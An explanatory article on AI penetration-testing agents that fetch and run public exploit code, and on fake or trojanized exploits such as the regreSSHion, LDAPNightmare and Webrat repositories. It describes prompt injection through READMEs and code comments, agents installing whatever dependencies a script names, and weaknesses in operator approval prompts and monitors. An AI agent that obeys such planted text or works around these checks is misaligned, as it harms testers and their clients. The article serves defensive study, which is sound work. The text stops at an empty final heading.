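# Security agents that download and run public exploit code to confirm vulnerabilities

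## How an agent confirms a vulnerability with public exploit code

A validation agent is an AI agent that runs exploit code to decide whether a computer is vulnerable to a known attack. Some of these agents search the web for exploit code published by strangers, download it and run it, much as human security testers have done for years. Criminals take advantage of this practice by publishing fake or booby-trapped exploits that infect the computers of people who run them. An agent's computer can be infected in the same way.

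The CVE Program, an international effort to catalog security flaws, defines a vulnerability in its *Terminology* glossary as a flaw in software, firmware, hardware or a service component that someone can exploit to damage its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Each vulnerability in the catalog has a public identifier, called a CVE, made up of a year and a number, so that vendors and researchers can refer to the same flaw. CVE-2024-6387, for instance, is a flaw in the server part of OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to machines remotely. Qualys, the security company that found the flaw, named it regreSSHion. According to its report *The regreSSHion Bug*, an attacker without a password can use the flaw to run commands as root, the account with full control of the machine. Developers fixed the same flaw after a 2006 report, but it came back in later code.

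A proof-of-concept exploit, or PoC, is code that someone publishes to show that a vulnerability is exploitable. El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya (2025) distinguish a PoC from a full exploit in *SecurePoC*. For a memory bug, a PoC may be an input that corrupts memory, while a full exploit uses that corruption to run the attacker's commands. In everyday usage, people often don't make this distinction. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) gathered 470,921 PoC reports from 13 platforms for *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*. Of these, 68.4% provide code, and the rest provide steps to follow or an input to enter.

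### Why version numbers are not enough

Running an attack is a drastic way to check for a vulnerability, but simple scanners are often wrong. A simple scanner connects to a service, reads the banner that contains the service's name and version, and looks that version up in a list of known vulnerabilities. This is quick, but NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a US government manual from 2008, lists a high rate of false positives as a drawback of vulnerability scanning.

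Backporting, which means applying a new fix to an old version, is one reason a scanner that relies on version numbers can report a flaw that has already been fixed. Red Hat, which distributes a version of Linux, gives the Apache web server as an example. Red Hat had shipped version 2.0.40 when the Apache developers found several security flaws and fixed them in 2.0.43. The newer version also changed the interface for add-on modules, so customers who upgraded would have had to recompile theirs. In such cases Red Hat applies only the security fix to the old version. The patched server keeps the old version number, so the scanner still flags it as vulnerable.

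Settings cause similar errors. Tenable's *OpenSSH < 9.9p2 MitM* describes a check in Nessus, the company's scanner, for a flaw that lets an attacker on the network path impersonate a server. An attacker can exploit the flaw only if the user has turned on an option that is off by default. Tenable notes that Nessus does not test for the flaw and relies on the version number OpenSSH reports.

Auditing tools that run inside the host can list every package on it. *HAVE* (2026), a paper on a verification engine that runs on the host, points out that a package list isn't enough to determine whether an attacker can reach the vulnerable code or whether some other protection has made it harmless.

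A working exploit proves that a vulnerability exists, which is the objective of the kind of test NIST calls validation. NIST warns that validation carries more risk than any other part of an assessment because it can damage the target. Penetration testers, whom organizations hire to attack their systems, have a further reason to take that risk, as their clients expect them to demonstrate that a vulnerability is exploitable, according to El Yadmani and colleagues. Time is also short. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), guidance from the security firm Mandiant, puts the mean time to exploitation at minus seven days, meaning that attackers often strike a week before a patch exists. It also reports that many security programs are moving toward agents that set up a test environment and run attacks to verify their own findings.

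### One run, step by step

The core of such an agent is a large language model, which produces text, and tools that turn some of that text into actions. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent observes the current state, selects an action, executes it and reasons over the result before selecting the next. A validation agent repeats this loop until it has identified the service, found a CVE, chosen a repository, read its instructions, installed the code's dependencies, run the code, read the output and reached a verdict.

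*Construction and Evaluation of LLM-based agents for Semi-Autonomous penetration testing* (Kobayashi, Fuchi and colleagues, 2025) includes a trace of much of this process, in which the system attacked a practice machine on Hack The Box, a training platform, while a human operator approved each command. The system first ran Nmap, which finds the ports where a machine accepts connections and the programs that answer there. It then probed the web server further and found Dolibarr 17.0.0, a business-management program. It searched for that name and version in the US National Vulnerability Database and on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and chose CVE-2023-30253, a flaw that lets a logged-in user run commands on the server.

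Next it had to choose a repository, the folder in which a GitHub user keeps a project, and download it. The agent has little evidence for deciding whom to trust at this step. GitHub does not vet exploits. Human testers look at how many users have starred, watched or copied a repository, according to El Yadmani and colleagues, but those counts measure popularity at best. Listings on threat-intelligence sites are no more reliable. Datadog Security Labs found that two such services, Feedly and Vulnmon, had automatically listed malicious repositories as PoCs because the repositories' names contained CVE numbers.

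An agent can get exploit code from a curated collection. In a run reported in *PentestMCP* (2025), which presents a toolkit for penetration-testing agents, the agent scanned a web server, received a list of CVEs and looked one of them up in Metasploit. Metasploit is a professional framework whose exploits have passed a review, but it and similar collections lack exploits for many CVEs, so people and agents turn to GitHub.

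In the trace by Kobayashi and colleagues, the system made several errors when it had to chain commands to fetch and run an exploit. One early command still had placeholders for the username and password. The system recovered by searching for references such as README files, where repository owners explain how to use their code, and rewriting its commands to fit. Reading instructions thus helps the agent succeed, and it also lets a stranger's text shape the commands the agent types.

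Many exploits also need other software packages. A Python project usually lists them in a file, and a single command fetches them all from a public registry. The same command also fetches transitive dependencies, which are packages that the listed packages need but that are not in the file themselves. None of this software is in the repository, so even a careful reading of the exploit does not cover it.

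Then the agent runs the script, giving it the target's address and whatever else it requires. In the Dolibarr case, the system first set its own machine to listen for a connection, so that the compromised server could connect back and accept commands. If a command prompt from the server appears, the agent has confirmed the vulnerability. If an error appears, the agent may correct the command, edit the exploit or try another repository.

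### The test machine and the target

A run involves a test machine, on which the agent runs the exploit code, and a target, the host whose vulnerability the agent is testing. A legitimate exploit uses the test machine only to send the attack, but nothing enforces this limit. The script has all the rights of the account that started it, so it can read files, open connections and install programs on the test machine whether or not it contacts the target.

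A trojanized exploit attacks the test machine that runs it, either instead of the target or in addition to it. The test machine is often more valuable than the target. It may hold passwords the customer supplied for the test, keys to cloud accounts, and scan results that list the customer's unfixed vulnerabilities. It also has a network route to the target, which an outside attacker may lack.

Running an exploit in a sandbox limits the harm that malicious code hidden in it can do, but some risk remains. *Don't eat the ChocoPoCs!* (2026), by YesWeHack, a company that runs continuous penetration tests, warns that even a sandboxed test can expose data about the engagement or about vulnerable targets. The agent has to give the exploit the target's address, a connection to it, and often a login, so any malicious code in the exploit has access to them too.

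Some exploits have to run on the target itself. Later in the same Hack The Box run, the agent downloaded one that uses CVE-2022-37706 to give an ordinary user administrator rights, copied it to the target, and ran it there. If the exploit had been trojanized, the agent would have put malware on the target, which in commercial work belongs to the customer.

### Three ways a run can go wrong

The most familiar failure is that the exploit code infects the test machine. The malware may be an infostealer, which collects passwords, cookies, files and system details and sends them to an attacker, or a remote access trojan, which gives the attacker ongoing ability to run commands on the machine. It can come with the script or with a package the script needs. A trojanized exploit can also contain a working attack on the target. The agent can then reach a correct verdict, with nothing in the result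 to make it suspect the code.

The code or its README can also mislead an agent into doing the damage itself. This is usually called prompt injection, where an AI system reads text in some material and treats it as an instruction. Czarniak advises security teams to treat source code as untrusted input, since an attacker can use comments or third-party packages to hide instructions to ignore a vulnerability or to send out the contents of environment variables, which often hold keys. An attacker may not even need to hide the instructions. The agent opens a README to find instructions to follow, so an open instruction to download and start some "helper" program looks like any other. There are recorded cases of AI agents running hostile code from a repository.

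The remaining failure can happen without an attacker, when the exploit does not work and the agent wrongly concludes that the target is not vulnerable. Dang and colleagues had eight participants try to reproduce 150 vulnerabilities from their PoC reports, and the participants could reproduce only 42 (28%) directly. An agent that took every first failure to mean "not vulnerable" would have been wrong about the other 108. This comparison somewhat overstates the agent's difficulty, because part of the participants' trouble was building the vulnerable system, and an agent testing a live target doesn't have to do that. The other main cause was incomplete reports, which an agent also faces. The typical report lacked about 30% of the components a reader needs.

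Bad exploit code has since become more common. In *The PoC Pollution Problem*, written for the security company GreyNoise, h0wdy and hrbrmstr (2025) complain of AI-generated exploits that do not work and waste the time of people who build attack detection. VulnCheck, a company whose analysts review new PoCs, reports in *death by 20k pocs* that fake AI exploits are common for high-profile vulnerabilities. However, its main reason for rejecting a GitHub repository is that it contains no exploit code.

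A working exploit proves that the target is vulnerable, but the target may still be vulnerable if the exploit fails. Czarniak points out that when an attack produces no clear outcome, an agent cannot reliably tell whether the vulnerability is absent or the attack was malformed. A malformed attack may also crash an unrelated process, and the agent may report the crash as confirmation. The risk of error is smallest when success is obvious, as with a memory bug that either crashes the program or does not, and larger for access-control flaws. A fake script can also print "vulnerable" without testing anything, which will fool an agent that reads only the output.

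### What changes when an agent replaces a person

The most visible effect of using an agent is speed. *PentestAgent* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in tests on Hack The Box machines, an agent working alone took 172 seconds over the exploitation stage, compared with 364 for a system that needed a person to carry out its advice. An agent also tries more repositories. Dang and colleagues raised the share of vulnerabilities they could reproduce from 28% to 78.7% by combining reports from several sources and using a language model to fill gaps and diagnose errors. Further attempts can therefore help, but for an agent using GitHub they can also mean running code from more unknown people.

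To collect exploits automatically for the agent in *Shell or Nothing* (2025), the developers searched GitHub by CVE number and kept 2,185 repositories from 6,514 candidates. They selected code that runs without manual interaction and attacks services on systems other than Windows. These criteria concern whether an agent can use an exploit and would not exclude a trojanized one.

An agent may also run exploit code without a person watching. A tester who installs packages by hand has a chance to notice an odd name in the list. YesWeHack's analysts avoided a trojanized exploit in June 2026 because they checked its dependencies before running anything and found one they did not recognize. Some earlier tools kept a person involved for other reasons. *PTHelper* (2024), an open-source assistant for penetration testers, finds and compiles exploits but leaves the final run to the tester, because an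 exploit might knock the target offline or need editing first. Kobayashi and colleagues kept an operator because language models hallucinate and some commands can damage a system. Neither project gave hostile exploit code as a reason, but a fully autonomous agent loses the chance for a person to catch it, as well as these other problems. After reviewing 100 papers on security agents, Nie and colleagues concluded that researchers have built agents that can act but have not yet set firm limits on what they may do.

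Backdoored exploit code is an old trap, and people have never avoided it reliably. Santander Security Research's *sshing the masses* describes backdoored exploits and tools from an earlier period and cites HoneyPoC, researcher Andy Gill's project that took advantage of people's readiness to run exploit code they had not checked. Curtis Brazzell ran a similar experiment and found what El Yadmani and colleagues call a remarkably high number of people running unverified PoCs from GitHub. The fake regreSSHion and LDAPNightmare exploits of 2024 and 2025 relied on the same readiness. People run unchecked code partly out of ignorance and partly because they are in a hurry. YesWeHack's team, which writes scanner modules within hours of a disclosure, concedes that urgency works against good habits even though everyone in the trade has heard the warning about untrusted code.

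## PentestAgent and other agents that find, download and run public exploits

PentestAgent, a research system from Shen and colleagues, takes a target's address and produces a working attack without a person choosing or starting the exploit. The team released a preprint in November 2024 and presented the system at the ASIA CCS security conference in August 2025. An unrelated open-source tool has the same name. According to the security news site Red Hot Cyber, it can work alone or under a user's guidance, and running its tools in a container is optional.

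### Four agents and two searches

PentestAgent divides the work among four agents. The reconnaissance agent scans the target and records the services running on it and their versions. The search agent looks online for ways to attack those services. The planning agent compares the search results with the scan results and decides which exploits to try, and the execution agent runs them.

The search agent first looks for vulnerabilities in a service, then for code that exploits them. It uses Google, vulnerability databases, GitHub and ExploitDB, a public archive of exploits. Unlike GitHub, ExploitDB marks some of its entries as verified. A Google search can lead to either site or to a blog.

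There is no standard way to run a public exploit, so the execution agent reads the repository's code and README to work out how to start the exploit and what to install first. If the exploit fails, the agent reads the error message and tries to fix the problem. This spares testers some tedious work, but it also means the agent treats obstacles as things to remove. If a script stops because a package is missing, the obvious fix is to install whatever package the script names, which could be a malicious one chosen by the script's author.

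### What the search agent asks about a repository

Before PentestAgent runs code from a repository, it uses a language model to check whether the repository contains an exploit, what effect the exploit has, which versions of the software it works on, and what it requires to run. Shen and colleagues include simplified versions of the prompts for this step in an appendix.

The answers help the agent pick an exploit that fits the target. None of the questions is about whether the code could harm the test machine, and the paper describes no check for malice at any other stage. The full prompts may include a check that the simplified ones omit, but the paper would probably have described it in the appendix or the description of the system.

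Asking whether a repository contains an exploit filters out those without exploit code, which VulnCheck's analysts also reject. A trojanized exploit gets through more easily. If an attacker copies a genuine exploit and adds malware, the copy is still relevant, has the right effect, and works on the same versions as the original. The model might come across the malicious lines while looking for version numbers, but the printed prompts don't instruct it to report them.

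### The VulHub results

Shen and colleagues tested PentestAgent on 67 targets from VulHub, a collection of ready-made vulnerable systems that researchers can run on their own computers. The agent succeeded on 74.2% of them with GPT-4 and 60.6% with GPT-3.5. Both models are now several generations old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but they show that an agent using models available in 2024 could already find public exploits and get them to work most of the time.

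The agent ran on a virtual machine with Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security-testing tools. A virtual machine gives the researchers' own computers some protection from the exploit code, but the agent still needed internet access for its searches and shared a network with the targets so that it could attack them. Sharing a network poses little risk in a laboratory, where the targets hold nothing of value, but it would be riskier on a company's own network.

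Nie and colleagues point out that final success on a task does not show whether an agent stayed within its scope or respected the limits on its tools, which a company would also want to know. A trojanized exploit would have counted toward PentestAgent's success rate as long as its attack on the target worked.

PentestAgent can try several exploits for the same vulnerability until one works, which means it also runs the ones that fail. A fake exploit that only infects the test machine would look like another failure. The agent would then move on to the next repository, where it might find a genuine exploit and reach a correct verdict, even though the machine was already infected.

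Other agents avoid strangers' repositories, either by using only Metasploit's reviewed exploits or by writing their own.

### Keeping a person in the run

Kobayashi and colleagues at Meiji University and LAC, a Japanese security company, built a system that also takes exploits from GitHub, but a person decides whether each command runs. A planning module keeps a tree of the tasks in the attack, and an execution module turns each task into commands. Both modules use several language models, so one can evaluate another's draft and a third can look up information to improve it.

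The published log of the Hack The Box run contains only selected parts of the full run, including the Dolibarr exploit and the later one that the system ran on the target. For each exploit, the system cloned a GitHub repository, copying the whole project to the test machine. The log contains no step between download and execution in which the system or the operator reads the code.

The operator saw each command together with the system's explanation of it. This works well for catching hallucinated or damaging commands, the dangers Kobayashi and colleagues had in mind, since a wrong address or an instruction to delete files is visible in the command. But the command that starts an exploit contains a file name and a few arguments, and it looks the same whether the file is clean or trojanized. The explanation adds little, because it comes from the same system that picked the repository. To catch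 a trojanized exploit, the operator would have to open the file, and the design does not require this.

Some operators would probably open it anyway. We can't estimate how many from the experiment, because its evaluation was qualitative and covered only one practice machine, which the team chose partly because Hack The Box rates it as easy.

*PTHelper*, the assistant from Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, leaves more of the work to the tester, who decides which exploits to run. It scans the target with Nmap, looks up CVEs for the services it finds, and downloads matching exploits from ExploitDB. It then lists the open ports, the CVEs for each port, the exploits for each CVE, and where each exploit is saved on disk. PTHelper also uses a language model to write up the results for the client.

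The list also shows whether the ExploitDB community has validated an exploit. Validation mainly means that somebody else got the exploit to work, but that person also had a chance to notice anything strange in it. PentestAgent's printed questions include nothing comparable about what other people have found.

To compile an exploit, PTHelper detects the programming language and searches the file for the compiler options that the exploit's author recommends. The tester may still have to edit the code to enter the target's address and port, which gives them a practical reason to look at it. They no longer have that reason if an agent fills in the address itself.

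### Decepticon's instructions for public exploits

By 2026, several open-source projects offered agents that look for public exploits on their own. Of these, PurpleAILAB's *Decepticon* (2025) most clearly documents how it handles the exploit code. It is an agent for red teaming, in which testers imitate a real attacker through a whole campaign. Its agents load "skills", text files with instructions for a particular kind of task. The skill for known vulnerabilities, listed as *cve* in Tessl's registry, requires the agent to use two lookup tools. One returns CVEs for a product and version, and the other returns links to exploits for a CVE on GitHub, ExploitDB, Packet Storm and similar sites.

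The agent's next step depends on the form of the exploit. If it is a single web request, the agent writes the request and sends it to the target. If it is a Metasploit module, the agent reads the module's source and reproduces the request, because Metasploit is slow to start and produces too much output. In both cases the agent doesn't run the third-party code, so malware in it can't start, although misleading text could still affect what the agent sends. A Python script is riskier because the agent downloads it, fills in the target's details, and runs it on the test machine.

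The skill includes two precautions for scripts: the agent must save the file to disk first, never feeding untrusted code straight from the web into the command line, and it should read the first 40 lines. PurpleAILAB's developers clearly know that the code may be dangerous, but the skill has no instructions on what to look for in those lines. The next step is to replace the placeholders for the target's address, so the agent may be reading the lines as much to find these as to check for safety. An attacker can put malicious code after the first 40 lines or in a package that the script imports.

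Only the version check is mandatory. An exploit for one release of Apache Struts, a framework for web applications, typically fails on another, so the agent should try a different CVE if the versions don't match. The developers, like PentestAgent's, put most of their effort into avoiding exploits that won't work.

An unclear result can lead the agent to take more risk. If a web request reaches the vulnerable page but no output comes back, the skill's suggestions include trying a Python script before giving up on the CVE. The agent would then run a stranger's program in place of a request it wrote itself. After three CVEs for the same product have failed, the agent has to switch to another kind of attack. This rule is meant to save time, but it also limits how much unknown code the agent runs against one product.

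Once an exploit works, the skill directs the agent to collect passwords, keys and configuration files from the target. If copies of these are on the test machine when the agent tries its next exploit, and that exploit is trojanized, it can steal them along with whatever was already there.

The security company Snyk rated the skill critical overall in an audit shown on Tessl. The critical finding is that the file is a playbook for attacking systems, which a penetration tester already knows and wants. Snyk rates the dangers to the tester lower, with medium for the instruction to download and run untrusted exploit code on the local machine and low for the risk of prompt injection from outside text. In its February 2026 audit of *cve-testing*, another skill for finding, adapting and running public exploits, Snyk had rated the injection risk medium. A tester who dismisses the critical rating as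 a false alarm could easily overlook the finding about untrusted code.

Decepticon runs all its commands in a Kali sandbox, according to PurpleAILAB. The sandbox is on a different network from most of the management services, such as the web dashboard and the component that connects to language models. This should make it harder for malware in the sandbox to attack those services. But malware could still reach the database that stores the agent's findings, which is on both networks so that the agent can write to it from the sandbox. The targets are also on the sandbox's network, so malware would have the same access to them as the agent does.

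Decepticon writes rules of engagement and a plan of operations before it sends anything to a target. PurpleAILAB's overview of the project does not mention approval of individual commands. Rules of engagement normally define which systems a tester may attack and how, so an agent can obey them and still run a trojanized exploit on its own machine.

### Approval and isolation in RedAmon and PentAGI

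RedAmon, an open-source agent that tests a system and can then propose fixes to its code, gives the operator more control. Its documentation for version 4.10.1 dates from May 2026. One of the agent's tools searches the web for CVE details and exploits, and another gathers information about a CVE from several sources, including exploits on GitHub. Its standard method for known CVEs uses Metasploit, but it also has a full Kali command line, so it can download and run other exploits.

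RedAmon can also search a local collection of security data, which includes ExploitDB, and then search the web only if it finds no good match there. This would reduce the agent's exposure to unknown pages, although the project presents it as a way to get faster results and work offline. The standard installation omits the collection because of its size, so the agent searches the web from the start.

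RedAmon runs all its attack tools in a Kali container. The agent, the container and the user share a project folder, which holds the agent's notes, draft reports and tool output, as well as any files the user uploads. This lets the user read a report while the agent is still working on it. It also lets an infostealer in the container copy all these files from one place and leave its own files where the user may open them. RedAmon's developers block the agent's file tools from reaching files outside the folder, but a downloaded exploit running in the container doesn't have to use those tools.

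With tool confirmation turned on, RedAmon pauses before using a high-impact tool so the operator can allow the action, deny it or change the command. These tools include the Kali command line and code execution, so running a downloaded exploit would trigger the prompt. An Nmap port scan triggers it too, and an operator who has approved twenty scans may not look closely at the next request. Like the approval step in the Meiji and LAC system, the prompt for a downloaded script shows the command but not the contents of the file. The operator can review the action better when the agent writes a program itself and submits it to the code-execution tool, because the request includes the program.

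RedAmon can also run several agents in parallel, each with its own approval panel, so one person may have several requests waiting at once. A project setting turns off the approval prompts. RedAmon's other safeguards mostly restrict which targets the agents can attack. For example, they block attacks on government and military domains and enforce the client's rules of engagement.

vxcontrol's *PentAGI* is closer to full autonomy. In documentation from April 2026, the project describes the agent as fully autonomous and lists Sploitus, a search engine for exploits, among its sources. Help Net Security's *PentAGI*, an article about the tool, describes how an orchestrator divides the work among a researcher that queries sources of known vulnerabilities, a developer that plans the attack, and an executor that runs the commands in isolated containers.

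PentAGI has an optional monitor that can step in when the agent makes the same tool call five times or makes ten calls in total. The monitor is a second language-model agent that checks for loops and lack of progress. It may recommend searching for an established solution instead of inventing a new one, which in penetration testing could well mean a public exploit. PentAGI also stores successful approaches for later use. If a trojanized exploit contained a working attack, the agent could record it as a success and use it again in another test.

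The project advertises complete isolation in Docker, the software that runs its containers. But for production use, vxcontrol strongly recommends running the worker containers on a separate server, to keep untrusted code away from the main system. One reason is that PentAGI's main service runs as root in the standard setup so that it can start and stop containers. vxcontrol warns that permission to control Docker amounts to root access to the whole machine. The exploit code runs in a worker container, which doesn't automatically have this permission. But if malware escaped its container on a single-server installation, it would be on the same machine as the main service, the database of past tests and the keys for the language models. PentAGI saves every command and its output, which would help an investigator find out which exploit was responsible.

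The original version of PentestGPT, which Gelei Deng and colleagues published in 2024, relied on a person to carry out the work, and the project still keeps it as a legacy package. According to Help Net Security's *PentestGPT* (August 2026), the current version uses the coding agents Claude Code or Codex to run tools and decides what to try next with no human in the loop. PentestGPT's developers support its use only in an isolated, disposable environment that contains nothing except authorized targets and the credentials the agent needs for its language model. If an exploit infects this environment, the operator can delete the environment and start again, but the malware may already have taken those credentials.

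## The fake regreSSHion and LDAPNightmare exploits

A validation agent could have downloaded either of two fake exploits, one from July 2024 and the other from January 2025. Both were crude, and a person who looked through the files had a good chance of noticing something wrong. An agent could have noticed too, if its developers had told it to look. Nobody has reported either fake infecting an AI agent, so the risk to agents is inferred from how they work.

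### The archive that spread on X

In July 2024, shortly after the regreSSHion flaw in OpenSSH became public, someone distributed an archive on the social network X that supposedly contained an exploit for it. Kaspersky's *Attack on cybersecurity researchers* reconstructs the story that came with the archive. According to that story, a server had a working exploit and was using it against a list of IP addresses, and anyone who wanted to investigate could download the exploit, the list and a payload, which is the code an attacker runs after breaking in.

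*From cheats to exploits*, a later report on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, points out that nobody had published a working exploit for regreSSHion at the time, which made the story tempting. The story also gave people a reason to expect malicious files in the archive, and Kaspersky thinks the attackers were counting on this. Researchers who work with obviously malicious code tend to turn off their security software and concentrate on the traffic between the exploit and the vulnerable server. Meanwhile, different malware could infect their own computers.

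The archive contained source code, several scripts and malicious binaries, which are compiled programs that a person can't easily read. The source code was a slightly edited copy of a non-working public PoC. One Python script simulated attacks on the listed servers and also started a binary called "exploit", which installed itself on the researcher's machine and fetched another payload from a remote server.

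To keep running, the malware saved code in a folder of programs that Linux runs every hour. It also copied itself into *ls*, the program that lists the files in a folder, so it started again whenever someone ran *ls*.

Kaspersky doesn't identify the additional payload or call the malware an infostealer. The malware types in its detection names for parts of the attack include a downloader, which fetches other malware, and a virus, which copies itself into other files. The attackers could decide later what the downloader would install, so we can't tell from the archive what they wanted from their victims.

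### An agent's run with the regreSSHion archive

An agent that found an affected version of OpenSSH on a server that month might have looked for an exploit. Agents such as PentestAgent and Decepticon get most of their exploits from GitHub, ExploitDB and similar sites, so they would probably have found the archive only if a web search led them to a post on X. That source was itself a reason for suspicion, and a rule against downloading code from social media would have kept the agent from downloading the archive.

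The lack of a working exploit made an agent without such a rule more likely to get that far. PentestAgent tries another exploit when one fails, and every genuine public exploit for regreSSHion would have failed. As an agent keeps searching, its sources are likely to become more obscure, and the first exploit that appears to work may be a fake.

After unpacking the archive, the agent would have tried to work out how to run the code. PentestAgent's questions about relevance, effect, versions and requirements probably wouldn't have exposed the fake, because the source code came from a real attempt to exploit the flaw. The binary was a better clue, because public exploits usually come as source code and the Python script started a program that the agent couldn't read.

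An agent might have assumed that "exploit" was the compiled version of the source code next to it. It could have tested this by deleting the binary and compiling the source itself. The resulting exploit would not have worked, but neither did any other public exploit at the time.

The list of IP addresses should also have stopped the agent. A validation agent has permission to test particular targets, and running an exploit with its own list of targets would exceed that permission. The script only simulated its attacks, but the agent couldn't have known this without reading the code. A filter that checks the agent's commands for forbidden addresses could have missed the list, since the addresses were in the archive and didn't have to appear in the commands.

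If the agent had replaced the list with its own target's address, it would have solved the scope problem, but its verdict would still have been worthless. The script only simulates an attack, so its output doesn't show whether the target is vulnerable.

The clearest sign of the malware appeared only when it ran and contacted a server other than the target. Allowing outbound connections only to the target would have blocked the additional payload, but not the changes to the test machine, which needed no connection. Kaspersky advises handling suspicious code in an isolated environment that cannot reach outside infrastructure. A validation agent can't fully follow this advice because it has to reach the target.

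The malware's methods of staying on a machine would also have worked differently on an agent's test machine. Changing *ls* or the folder of hourly jobs normally requires root rights. Careful Linux users work without them most of the time, but a program in a Docker container has them inside the container by default. The hourly job might never have run, since many containers don't run a scheduler. The infected *ls* would have been more effective, because agents list files often. Deleting the container after the test would have removed both, but they would have remained if the operator kept it for the next test.

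### The copy of SafeBreach's exploit

The people behind the fake LDAPNightmare exploit had a working one to imitate. LDAPNightmare (CVE-2024-49113) is a flaw in how Windows handles LDAP, a protocol for looking up users and computers in an organization's directory. An attacker can use the flaw to crash the service. Microsoft fixed it on December 10, 2024, together with CVE-2024-49112, a critical LDAP flaw that lets an attacker run code on the target.

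The security company SafeBreach published an exploit for the crash less than a month later, according to Arghire's SecurityWeek article *Infostealer Masquerades as PoC Code Targeting Recent LDAP Vulnerability*. SafeBreach argued that the flaw was as important as the critical one. It said an attacker could crash any unpatched Windows server as long as a DNS server, which translates names into addresses, was accessible from the internet.

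In January 2025 the security company Trend Micro described a malicious repository that appeared to be a fork of the original, meaning a copy of the GitHub project under another user's account. Developers often fork projects to change or improve the code, so another copy of a popular exploit would not look odd. In this copy, someone had replaced the Python files with a Windows program called *poc.exe*, compressed with UPX, a tool that makes programs smaller but also harder to inspect.

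When started, the program placed a script for PowerShell, a Windows command language, in a temporary folder and ran it. This script created a scheduled job that ran a second, encoded script. The second script downloaded a third from Pastebin, a text-sharing site. The third script found the machine's public IP address and uploaded it using FTP, an old file-transfer protocol.

The malware then collected details of the computer, its running processes, network addresses and adapters, and installed updates. It also listed the contents of the Downloads, Recent, Documents and Desktop folders. It compressed all this into a ZIP file and uploaded it to an external FTP server, using a login written into the code.

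Trend Micro calls this information-stealing malware, but the company's list of stolen data doesn't include passwords, cookies or the contents of files. The data could still be valuable if it came from a penetration tester. File names may reveal who the tester's clients are, and the list of updates shows which security fixes the machine lacks. An attacker could use it to decide which victims are worth attacking again.

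### An agent's run with the LDAPNightmare repository

An agent was much more likely to find the fake LDAPNightmare exploit than the regreSSHion archive, because the fake was in a GitHub repository. It might have found SafeBreach's original exploit as well. Unusually, the original was identifiable and came from a security company, so the agent could have used it and ignored any forks. A rule that allowed all code from GitHub would not have blocked the fake.

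Trend Micro recommends confirming who owns a repository, reading its commit history, and looking for reviews or discussions by other users. It also advises caution with repositories that have few stars, forks or contributors, especially if they claim to be widely used. An agent can check all of this quickly. For the LDAPNightmare fake, the most useful check would probably have been to compare it with the original, which would have shown that the Python files were missing and a new program had been added. The number of stars would have been a weaker clue, because a genuine exploit's repository also starts with none.

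Trend Micro says that the repository seemed normal at first glance but that an executable was out of place in a Python project. Even without the comparison, an agent with no knowledge of malware could catch this by listing the files and refusing to run anything it has no source code for. This rule would occasionally reject a genuine exploit, since some include compiled files, but here the agent would have lost nothing because SafeBreach's version was available.

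Reading the code would not have helped much. A language model reviewing the repository would have found a compressed program, and even if the model had unpacked it, the program did not contain the script that Trend Micro saw being downloaded from Pastebin.

On many agents' test machines, *poc.exe* wouldn't have started, because it is a Windows program. PentestAgent ran on Kali Linux, as do the sandboxes of Decepticon and RedAmon. But an agent might treat this as an error to fix. It could install Wine, which runs some Windows programs on Linux, or look for a Windows machine to use. The malware would probably still have failed under Wine, because it relied on PowerShell and a Windows scheduled job, but it would have worked on a real Windows machine.

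Once the malware was running, it connected to Pastebin and an FTP server, neither of which was the target. An agent that watched only the program it had started could have missed these connections, because the scheduled job runs separately. Network rules would have caught them regardless of which process made them. Such rules need exceptions, since a genuine exploit may have to involve other machines, as SafeBreach's condition about a DNS server suggests LDAPNightmare does. An operator would have to find out what the genuine attack needs and allow only that.

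An agent would probably also have reached the wrong verdict. Trend Micro does not describe the fake exploit attacking an LDAP server, so an unpatched target would have kept running. An agent that checked the target after the run would have seen no crash and might have concluded that the target was safe. It would not have been fooled by a message claiming success, though, because a crash is easy to confirm from outside.

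The rules of engagement might also have forbidden the agent from running any exploit for this flaw, because a successful test crashes a service that the client may depend on. A rule meant to protect the target would then also have protected the test machine from the fake exploit.

### Webrat and repositories full of instructions

Later attackers put more work into their repositories. Webrat is a remote access trojan that first spread in early 2025, disguised as pirated software and as cheats for games such as *Counter-Strike* and *Roblox*. By September 2025, its operators were also offering it on GitHub disguised as exploits for recent vulnerabilities, only some of which already had a working exploit.

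Kaspersky's researchers found the campaign in October and listed 15 repositories in Securelist's report, covering ten CVEs and 13 GitHub accounts. Two of the CVEs had three fake repositories each, all six under different accounts. An agent that searched for either CVE could have found three repositories that looked like independent work by different people. If the first had produced no result, the agent could have moved on to another copy of the same malware.

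Each repository described in detail the vulnerability, the affected systems, how to install and use the exploit, and how to reduce the risk. The descriptions were worded so similarly that Kaspersky's researchers concluded a machine had written them. Such a description would have answered most of PentestAgent's questions about an exploit, perhaps accurately, since an attacker can copy correct facts about a vulnerability.

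The download was far more suspicious than the description. It was a password-protected ZIP file containing four files. One was empty and had the password in its name, which is visible without unlocking the archive. The others were a damaged file that served as a decoy, the malicious program, and a short script to start the program.

Password protection makes an archive harder for automatic scanners to inspect. Researchers sometimes lock real malware samples this way so that nobody runs them by accident, but there is little reason to lock a PoC and leave the password beside it. An agent might treat the password as a small problem to solve before running the exploit.

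The malicious program gave itself administrator rights, turned off the Windows Defender antivirus and downloaded Webrat. The trojan lets attackers control the machine, log keystrokes, record the screen, and watch and listen through the webcam and microphone. It also steals data from cryptocurrency wallets and from Telegram, Discord and Steam accounts. According to ThaiCERT's *New WebRAT Malware Campaign Disguises Itself as Fake Vulnerability Exploit Code* (2025), an alert from Thailand's computer emergency team, the malware changes the Windows Registry and creates scheduled tasks so that it survives a restart. GitHub removed the repositories, but users with infected machines still had to remove the malware themselves, as TechRadar's *Dangerous WebRAT malware now being spread by GitHub repositories* notes.

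Kaspersky's researchers think the attackers were targeting students and inexperienced security workers. They argue that a competent professional examines exploits on an isolated machine with no sensitive data, webcam or microphone, and that an experienced one would easily recognize Webrat, which had hardly changed since its earlier campaigns. Like a professional, an agent often works in a sandbox with no game accounts or webcams to exploit, but it tends to follow installation instructions as a beginner would. In a sandbox, the greater danger would be Webrat's remote control, which an attacker could use to explore whatever the test machine can reach.

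### Fake exploits and security tools in 2026

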